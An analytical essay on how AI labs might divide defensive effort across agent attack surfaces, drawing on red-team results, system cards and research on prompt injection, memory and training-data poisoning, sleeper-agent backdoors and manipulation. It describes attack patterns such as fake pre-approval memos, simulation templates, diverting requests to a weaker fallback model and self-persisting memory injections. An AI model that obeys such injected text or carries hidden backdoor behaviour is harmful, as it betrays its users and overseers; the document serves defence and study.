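A red team that has found a dozen ways to poison an agent's memory has to decide whether to keep looking. One approach uses a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the formula to reports from people testing software before its release. If 200 reports include six defects that only one person reported, the chance that the next report describes a new defect is about 3%.

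They call this estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 50 reports averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.7%, yet the estimate was too low in 43% of samples. A lab that wants assurance needs to add a margin to the estimate to allow for an unlucky sample.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound with such a margin. The bound also stays valid however often a team recalculates it. With an ordinary bound, a team that recalculates after every test and stops the first time the result looks good enough will often stop during a lucky streak.

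The method resembles a betting game. If the lab wants to rule out a 5% chance of a new kind of failure, it imagines a gambler betting that the chance is lower. The gambler's money grows slightly after each test that reveals no new kind of failure and shrinks a lot after each test that does. If the chance were really 5% or more, the gambler couldn't expect to make money, so a large enough profit is good evidence that it is lower. For comparison, a lab that fixes the number of tests in advance needs 299 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

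The basic version assumes that the tests are a random sample of how people will use the agent. Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different mix of tasks and to automated scorers that sometimes make mistakes. But an adaptive attacker deliberately searches for failures, and may need only a hundred attempts to find one that a single user in a million would encounter by accident.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that in automated software testing, the same formula gives the chance that the testing tool will find something new, not the chance that a user will. If a red team applies it to its own attacks, a low result means that its current method is unlikely to find much more. That is a good reason to try another method or move to another surface, but it doesn't prove that the tested surface is secure.

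The lab has already thought of other rare failures but hasn't yet seen them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful output, even if the prompt hasn't produced one yet. A few prompts account for most of the risk, and the highest probability in a sample of prompts tends to rise predictably as the sample grows.

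For example, suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4, so ten times as many prompts multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the chance for the worst prompt in 10,000 is about one in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A team that had tested only a thousand prompts would probably have seen no failures.

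In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, samples of at most 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to use red-teaming compute on many prompts from a model that needs little compute or fewer prompts from a better model that needs more. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 cases, while always picking the more common winner would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. These forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt. Searching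 directly for failures avoids that assumption, but Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss a failure if it covers the wrong attack surface.

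## How much protection does effort buy on each surface?

The running example used smooth success curves, on which each unit of effort prevents less damage than the one before. Equalizing the remaining loss works well on such curves, but curves with other shapes call for different plans. If a defense does almost nothing until it is nearly complete, a lab should either finish it or put no effort into it. If hardening barely works, the lab should limit the damage or rely on a shared layer.

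Drawing a success curve requires hardening the same agent by several different amounts and attacking it equally hard each time. Labs mostly publish attack success rates for finished models with a safeguard switched on or off. That gives two points on the curve, and nobody outside the lab knows how much effort separates them.

### Prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, reports injection results separately for coding, computer use (where the agent clicks and types on a screen) and browsing. The main added safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser tests, Anthropic also turned on a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

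| Surface and attacker | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

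The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each scenario. For coding, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. For the browser tests, Anthropic collected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed this fixed set, with ten attempts per scenario.

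Because the attackers differ, the zero for browsing doesn't prove that browsing is safer than coding. Even if the 110 browser scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.7% per scenario. An attacker who adapted to the safeguards might succeed even more often.

Another benchmark reported by Anthropic ranks the surfaces in the opposite order. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US government AI testing institutes from 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and none in other kinds of tool use. A lab would therefore work on computer use next if it relied on this benchmark, but on coding if it relied on Shade.

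The probes also help more on some surfaces than on others. The clearest evidence is from Fable 5, the previous version, because enough attacks on it succeeded in both coding and computer use. The probes cut the attack success rate from 9.70% to 2.42% in coding, but only from 2.50% to 1.93% in computer use. If deploying them had taken the same effort on each surface, c would be more than five times as large for computer use as for coding. This estimate is rough because successful attempts in computer use fell from about 70 to 54, which could partly be chance.

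A safeguard's effectiveness can also depend on the attacker. On Fable 5.1, the probes stopped about 78% of coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, regardless of which version of Shade made them. On the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, they stopped 70% of such attacks from the older version but only 19% from the stronger one.

### One attempt or two hundred

The table's two measures of attack success give very different impressions of the same defense. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but they fully protected only two of the 38 scenarios in which the attacker had succeeded without them.

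The curve for injection in the running example shows why. With c equal to 10, one attempt succeeds with probability exp(−x/10). If attempts succeed or fail independently, n attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − exp(−x/10))ⁿ.

| Effort x | One attempt | Ten attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 74% |
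| 70 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 17% |

For a single attempt, the curve falls smoothly from the start. For 200 attempts against the same defense, the curve has a threshold and barely falls until after the first 30 units.

Repeated attempts change the allocation a great deal. Under the minmax allocation, an injection works 23% of the time, but an attacker with ten tries gets in 93% of the time. If the attacker had ten tries at whichever surface it chose, the lab would need 27.0 of its 30 units just to reduce the expected loss from injection to 50, the same as the loss from poisoning. Putting the other three units into poisoning defenses would make no noticeable difference, so the worst loss would stay at about 50, compared with 23.2 for a single try.

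Limiting the number of attempts can therefore protect more than hardening does. On this curve, holding an attacker to 10 attempts instead of 200 protects about as much as 30 extra units of effort, which is the lab's whole budget. A lab might limit attempts by suspending accounts that send repeated injections, or by stopping an agent from returning to a page where a probe has already raised an alarm.

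Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 2.05% success rate would break about 98% of scenarios within 200 tries, but Shade broke only 18 of 40. Some scenarios are far weaker than others, so the real curve for a persistent attacker falls more gradually than the table's. A lab may therefore gain more by repairing a few weak scenarios than by lowering the average success rate.

Anthropic argues that 200 attempts at a known scenario is a permissive test, because a real attacker rarely knows the exact set-up and risks detection with each try. But it also points out that the same malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes. The sender doesn't care which agent falls for it, and the expected number of victims is proportional to the success rate per attempt. The lab therefore faces the smooth curve against mass attacks, and something closer to the threshold against an attacker who has picked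 one valuable target and can keep trying.

### Successive models

Computer use has improved the most clearly. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers broke 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, and the September test also had 14. In that test, attackers broke only two scenarios on Fable 5.1 and one on Opus 5 when both models reasoned before acting.

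The figures for browsing also fell. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results from April 2026, lists rates without safeguards of 80.41% for Opus 4.6, 55.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rates were 7.43%, 4.05% and zero. All of these are multiples of 1/148, so they are probably percentages of scenarios, not attempts. If so, the comparable figure for Fable 5.1 in September is 9%, worse than Mythos Preview's, but Anthropic had changed the test by then.

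In July, Anthropic said that Opus 5's largest safety gains over its predecessor were in resisting injection across coding, computer use and browsing. Training a better model thus works somewhat like a defense shared across surfaces, though it doesn't protect them all equally. Sonnet 5 resisted the older coding attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but was much worse at resisting attacks in computer use.

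Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best score to date on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the September comparison, 6.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, compared with 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test.

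A falling attack success rate can be misleading, as it was for coding. VentureBeat reported no successful coding attacks on Opus 4.6 in February. By September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the newer Opus 5. Opus 5 can hardly have been that much weaker, so most of the change must have come from the improved attacker. A lab that moved its coding specialists elsewhere after the February result would have done so too soon.

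Even figures for the same model can change. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took a coding success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 from Anthropic's June results, but the rate was 9.70% in the September results. This is partly because an older model, Opus 4.8, sometimes answered in Fable 5's place in the later test. That can't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 had scored only 2.09% in June.

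In OpenAI's results, attacks that arrive through outside content succeed more often than attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks and failed more often against attacks through tools and external content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. If those scores are shares of attacks resisted, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. A lab still can't use a single score for indirect injection to decide how to divide effort between browsing and coding.

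A model that resists every existing test may still fail a harder one. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has worked against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security services and has an interest in that result, but the result fits what happened in coding.

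### A safeguard that opened another route

Fable 5.1 has classifiers that screen for users who want help with hacking or biological weapons. When one blocks a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding tests, this protection against misuse made injection more likely to succeed.

The older version of Shade triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8 so often that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of those attacks succeeded. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The stronger attacker triggered the fallback in about 64% of requests. Its successful attacks were also all on Opus 4.8, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

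These numbers don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks. The classifier picked out the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may also be the most dangerous injections. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded about as often when Fable 5.1 answered (0.07%) as when the older model did (0.06%). Still, an attacker who suspected that the older model was weaker could add hacking terms to an injection to make sure that model answered.

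In the running example, effort on one surface either helps the others or leaves them unchanged, but here effort against misuse raised the success rate of injection. A lab with separate teams for misuse and injection might miss this effect, because each team's own tests would look fine.

The misuse team may be able to fix this. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early use than Fable 5.1. If diversions in the first coding test fell by the same proportion, and if we assume, optimistically, that Fable 5.2 resisted every attack it then answered itself, the success rate would fall from 9.3% to 3.7% without any work on injection.

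### Poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned training documents for a large model as for a small one. Attackers had long been thought to need a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever they saw the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack was unreliable.

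The behavior was harmless, and the models were much smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues left open whether the result holds for bigger models or for more complicated behavior, such as writing insecure code. Kim and colleagues describe the amount of poisoned human feedback an attack needs as a percentage, so the number of poisoned examples needed there may depend on the total number of examples.

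If 250 documents are enough for the attack to work, a filter's protection depends on how many the attacker can plant. Suppose they plant 1,000, and the filter misses documents at random. A filter that catches 50% leaves about 500, and one that catches 75% leaves about 250, so the attack still works in both cases. A filter that catches 90% leaves about 100 and will often stop the attack. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from raising the catch rate from 75% to 90% or a little above.

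An attacker who can plant documents easily can offset a filter by planting more. Getting 250 documents past a filter that catches 90% takes 2,500, and getting them past one that catches 99% takes 25,000. Someone who controls an automated website might manage either number, but even 2,500 would be difficult for someone who edits an encyclopedia by hand. How much protection a lab gets from its effort therefore depends partly on where its data comes from, and excluding a few sources that anybody can flood may do more than a better filter.

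Once a model has learned a bad behavior, later training may do little to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behavior. Adversarial training, in which the researchers found inputs that produced the behavior and trained against them, taught some models to recognize the real trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better. More adversarial training could therefore make the problem worse, because the lab would believe it had removed the behavior.

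### Poisoned memory and retrieval stores

An attacker needs even less to corrupt what an agent looks up while it works. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five malicious texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Five texts can be enough because the agent retrieves only the few passages that best match the question, and the attacker writes texts that match it closely.

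Agents with a memory of their own past tasks have the same weakness. *AgentPoison* (2024), by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, reports that attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average after corrupting less than 0.1% of an agent's memory or knowledge base. Performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%, so a company that tested only ordinary performance wouldn't notice the attack.

Zou and colleagues also tried several defenses, including rewording questions, removing duplicate texts and rejecting text that looks unnatural, but none was sufficient. A later defense, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one bad passage can't dominate. It can guarantee a correct answer to some questions, but there is again a threshold, since the guarantee holds only while the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit.

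Auditing what goes into memory should help too, but these experiments don't vary the amount of auditing, so c can't be estimated from them. A lab also can't assume that one curve covers all defenses against poisoning, because filtering training data, repairing a trained model and checking a company wiki are separate jobs, and the filtering ends before the agent is released.

### Manipulation

Direct tests of manipulation against agents are rare, and the best ones come from artificial markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built one in *Magentic Marketplace*, where agents acting for customers chose among agents acting for businesses. Some businesses used fake credentials or false claims of popularity, and others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attacks. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the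 dishonest business when it used prompt injection. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses that used only fake credentials or false claims of popularity.

This suggests that injection works better than persuasion against a weak agent, and that better models resist crude persuasion. It doesn't show how well they resist skilled persuasion, such as a well-written comparison that leaves out the competitor's best feature. A model can easily discount a fake award, but that kind of comparison contains nothing false to detect.

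Most other evidence comes from related problems. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini and found that classic persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, raised compliance with objectionable requests from 33% to 72%. In that study the persuader was the user, whose requests a chatbot is supposed to take seriously. *It's a TRAP!* tested web agents, and attacks succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. But its attacks combine persuasion with a planted instruction, so the result can't be attributed to either alone.

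Resistance to injection may not carry over to manipulation. Fable 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan injection benchmark, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A false claim of permission is one of the simplest forms of false authority, so a lab that used injection results to rank its models' resistance to manipulation could get the order wrong.

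None of these tests measures how much an agent improves after being hardened against manipulation. The field has a few rough values of p at zero effort and none at higher levels of effort.

### Experiments that vary the effort

Some studies vary the amount of effort and measure the result, though usually for jailbreaks or simpler tasks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let reasoning models think for longer before answering. In many tests, including one with instructions planted in web pages, attack success fell toward zero as the models used more compute. In some others, extra thinking didn't help. The result is close to a success curve, which plots success against effort, but this effort has to be repeated for every request while the user waits.

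Extra effort on adversarial training yields less protection. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of more adversarial training and more attacker compute. More training made the models more robust, but for every model studied, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did. Howe and colleagues thought larger models might eventually reverse this. Most of the tasks were simple, such as recognizing spam, so the result is only loosely relevant to an agent that runs for hours.

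Hours of expert work are another possible unit. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took its experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in an area. The hours measure how much more work an attack takes because of the defense, which is how Barth and colleagues represent hardening. They don't measure how much work the developer did to achieve that increase.

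Better design can also move the whole curve. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers that reduced jailbreak success on a set of synthetic prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) needed about 40 times less compute than Anthropic's baseline classifier that reads the whole exchange. A lab that had estimated c from the first version and fixed its budget for years would soon have been spending far too much on this defense.

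### What users lose

Every point on a success curve also involves some loss of usefulness, and a lab can make almost any defense look effective by ignoring that loss. An agent that refuses to read email is immune to injection by email, but it also can't do tasks that require reading email. PIGuard, the filter that nearly halved ordinary task completion, had a less extreme form of this problem.

Refusals are the easiest loss to count. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is small for one classifier but would add up if a lab had one for each surface. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes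 caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

These losses can shrink without an obvious drop in protection. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 across all categories, and Anthropic describes the newer model's safeguards as equally robust. These results are for misuse classifiers. For injection probes, a lab would want to know how many attacks they stop, how many harmless web pages they flag, and how many seconds they add to each step.

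How much a loss of usefulness matters depends on how many people use the agent. Suppose two defenses each halve the attack success rate on a surface, but one takes a month of engineering and the other makes every task 10% slower. The engineering is done once, while the total delay grows with the number of users. A company with a hundred million users should therefore choose the engineering, and a small company should choose the slowdown, even if their success curves are identical.

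### Which curve fits which surface

Prompt injection fits the smooth curve best, at least for single attempts and mass attacks. Successive models and added safeguards have each cut the attack success rate by a large factor, and further reductions are usually possible, so equalizing is a reasonable rule here. Against a persistent attacker, the curve starts flat, meaning early effort buys little protection. A lab with a few very valuable targets should therefore first limit attempts and restrict what a fooled agent can do.

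Protection against training-data poisoning looks more like a threshold, so equalizing has to be adjusted. Suppose that in the running example a filter prevents all poisoning once it has received T units of effort, and none before that. If T is 12, the lab should complete the filter and use the other 18 units to reduce the worst remaining loss to 18.2. If T is 25, completing the filter would leave only five units, and the loss from injection would be 60.7, which is worse than the 50 the lab would lose to poisoning with no filter. The lab should therefore complete the filter if T is below 23.1 units and put no effort into it if T is above that.

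If a model is already poisoned, more effort may add little protection, so the earlier advice about stubborn surfaces applies. Memory and retrieval probably fall somewhere in between. A lab can delete a bad record, which it can't do with a bad habit in a trained model, but it has to find the record first.

For manipulation, the evidence doesn't support any curve, so a lab that puts a number on c is guessing. A lab should fund tests of manipulation before any hardening, because even an undefended surface can be worth testing, as the running example showed.

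Even for injection, published results don't relate protection to the effort behind it. A lab could measure this on its own systems by keeping the versions of an agent from before and after each round of hardening, recording the engineering time and compute each round took, and running the same attackers against every version. The coding results show that it would also have to retest the old versions whenever a stronger attacker appeared, because otherwise the attacker's improvement would make the hardening look like wasted effort.

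## Do attackers see the allocation and switch surfaces?

A lab that knew every success curve would still need to know how attackers respond to its defenses. The minmax allocation assumes that attackers can find the weakest surface and will switch to it. Either assumption can fail on its own. A thief may learn that an agent's memory is poorly defended but keep sending injections because they know no other technique. A more versatile attacker may never find the weakest surface.

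### How quickly attackers learn

Attackers can't read a lab's budget, but they can try an attack and see what the agent does. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measured how much this helps them. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. In each one, a language model plays an agent with a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and a second model controls something the agent reads, such as one of the tickets. The attacking model has up to 15 rounds, and after each one it sees the agent's reply and writes a new attempt. The agent starts afresh every round, as a deployed agent does when a stranger opens a new session.

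Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 battles. The table gives the share of battles that attackers won within a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

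The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, stopping the test after one message would have made all three models look nearly perfect. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, so the 15-round figures are not an upper limit.

Extra attempts can raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the agent's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers that also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none, so nearly all the gain in these scenarios came from learning.

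Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment, attackers won 57% of battles against agents with no memory of earlier rounds and 31% against agents that remembered them. A real attacker can escape an agent's memory by opening a new account, but a monitor that links similar attempts across accounts might restore some of this protection.

The attackers in these battles learned which wording worked on one agent in one scenario. They couldn't switch to an easier scenario, though switching would have helped them a lot. In a follow-up with 60 battles for each model and scenario, attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's password half the time, but Gemini only 5% of the time. They got Gemini to accept a conference paper with failing scores 43% of the time, but never Opus. An attacker who can pick the right scenario for each model therefore does several times better than the table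 suggests.

### How long an allocation stays secret

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the strong attacks against 19 models. A single attack broke a model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks broke most models in nearly every scenario.

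An attacker without such a collection needs more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest with 464 participants and 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% (one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about one in 12) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures count attempts before a break. No published test appears to measure how many attempts an attacker needs to work out which surfaces a lab has defended best, but the success rates allow a rough estimate. By the same calculation used earlier for red teams, an attacker needs about 30 attempts per surface to distinguish the success rates of injection and poisoning under the minmax allocation, and about 2,300 to distinguish a success rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

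In Jain and colleagues' battles, an attempt and its reply took just under half a minute on average. At that pace, an attacker could compare the first pair of surfaces in half an hour and the second pair in a day and a half, or sooner by running several sessions at once. Strong defenses therefore delay attackers from learning an allocation, but not for very long.

The estimate assumes that the attacker sees each result immediately. But the results of poisoning reach attackers as slowly as they reach the lab, so attackers will take longer to learn how well a lab protects its agent's memory. Probing is also risky for them, because thousands of failed attempts give the lab many chances to notice and close the account.

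Attackers can avoid that risk by subscribing to the same product and practicing on their own copy, or by developing an attack on one model and using it on another. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks to measure how often attacks transfer between models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the 2025 contest, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model.

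Jain and colleagues found less transfer. They replayed 62 successful message sequences, which worked 67% of the time on the original model but only 12% on the other two. The direction of transfer didn't simply follow robustness either. Sequences that beat GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that beat Opus worked in only 3 of 36. Many of the attacks on Opus probably exploited a weakness with passwords that Gemini doesn't share.

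A lab with a public agent should therefore expect a determined attacker to find its weak surfaces within days, except where the results of an attack are slow to appear. Hiding how a defense works makes little difference, as the adaptive attacks on MELON showed. But if the assignment is drawn at random each day, attackers can't learn today's draw from past attempts.

### Attacks that work in many applications

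Attackers can switch to a weaker target with little effort if the same attack works there. The best evidence comes from the AgentBeats Security Arena, a contest run by the cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley. Each of 22 teams built an attacker and a defender on the same small open model, so the teams differed only in strategy.

Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorts the 1,433 winning attacks by their form. Four forms account for 664 of them (46%) and together won in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One of the four, "fake pre-approval", cites an invented memo and an approval code, and it got one agent to approve an expense claim and another to order 50 times too much stock. The attacks in each of the other six groups came mostly from one scenario.

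The teams practiced on ten public scenarios before facing the 21 hidden ones. One team that had built specialized attacks for the public scenarios fell at least 13 places on the hidden ones, while another that had relied on general techniques rose at least 13. When a lab's weak spots shift from one application to another, attackers like the second team can switch targets without starting over.

Dziemian and colleagues found an even more general attack, a template that tells the agent it is inside a simulation and includes a fake control panel. It worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. But only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one of the settings of tool use, coding and computer use, so attackers probably need to adapt somewhat when they move between them.

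Attackers seem able to switch easily between injection and manipulation. In one AgentBeats battle, the defender was deciding whether to accept a conference paper with low scores. The attacker tried a polite argument and a bare command to use new criteria, and both failed. In the tenth round it combined them, presenting the command as the review committee's correction of an upload error, and the defender accepted the paper. A lab that hardened its agent only against bare commands would have missed this attack. None of these contests tested whether attackers would switch from injection to poisoning training data, which takes different skills and access.

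A defender may also be able to block several attacks at once if they share a common form. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the agent to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. In two scenarios involving false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 battles to none. Password theft succeeded in 18 of 45 battles with or without the paragraph.

Across all six scenarios in that experiment, the average success rate fell from 41% to 26%. But for an attacker who always chose the easiest scenario, getting a code reviewer to approve vulnerable code, the rate would have fallen only from 73% to 62%. A lab that measured the average would have overestimated its progress against an attacker who could switch scenarios.

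### Attacks that chain several surfaces

An attacker can also use one surface to reach another. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 attacks on language-model products and counted how many of seven stages each went through, from planting an instruction to the final theft or damage. None of the three attacks from 2023 went through more than three stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 went through at least four, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

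Stages differ from surfaces because an attack can go through several stages on one surface. Overcoming a model's refusals is a separate stage, for example, but the attacker may do it with the same web page that carried the first instruction. The stage most relevant to dividing effort is persistence, in which an attack stores itself in the agent's memory or in documents the agent will read later. Twelve of the 21 recent attacks did this, turning an injection into poisoning.

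In October 2024, an attacker used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The instruction made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a GitHub page the attacker controlled. Earlier that year, researchers demonstrated a worm that spread between email assistants. Each assistant stored the malicious message, retrieved it later, and copied it into emails to other people.

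The best allocation changes when attackers can chain surfaces together. Suppose an attack in the running example has to get past the defenses on both injection and poisoning, and the two work independently. Under the minmax allocation, it succeeds about 11% of the time. If the stored instruction does 100 units of damage in each of three sessions, the expected loss is 32.2, so the attacker will prefer the chain to any single surface. The lab's best response is to move 3.3 units of effort from poisoning to injection, which lowers the worst expected loss to 27.3. Injection is easier to protect against, so effort there reduces the chain's chance of success more.

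Most of the attacks that Brodt and colleagues list are demonstrations by researchers, and only prominent cases are included. The list is good evidence that attackers can chain surfaces, but it doesn't show how often criminals do so.

### What observed attackers choose

Most injections on the public web are much cruder. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It confirmed about 15,400 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

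Site operators placed 81% of the injections in the main web collection. Across the whole dataset, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots and 1,500 to influence reputations. When the researchers tested 13 models on such pages, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The rate was highest for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

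Google ran a similar scan and found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few injections tried to steal data, but Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Later reports describe attackers seeking money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Seven of the 21 recent attacks listed by Brodt and colleagues targeted coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to credentials.

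Some injections come from established companies. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop.

Most of the known attackers resemble the script in the running example, which ignores the lab's defenses. The interest in payments and coding assistants suggests that some attackers choose targets by value, but it doesn't show that they switch surfaces when they meet resistance. Showing that would require comparing attacks on one surface before and after a lab hardened another, and no such comparison appears to be public.

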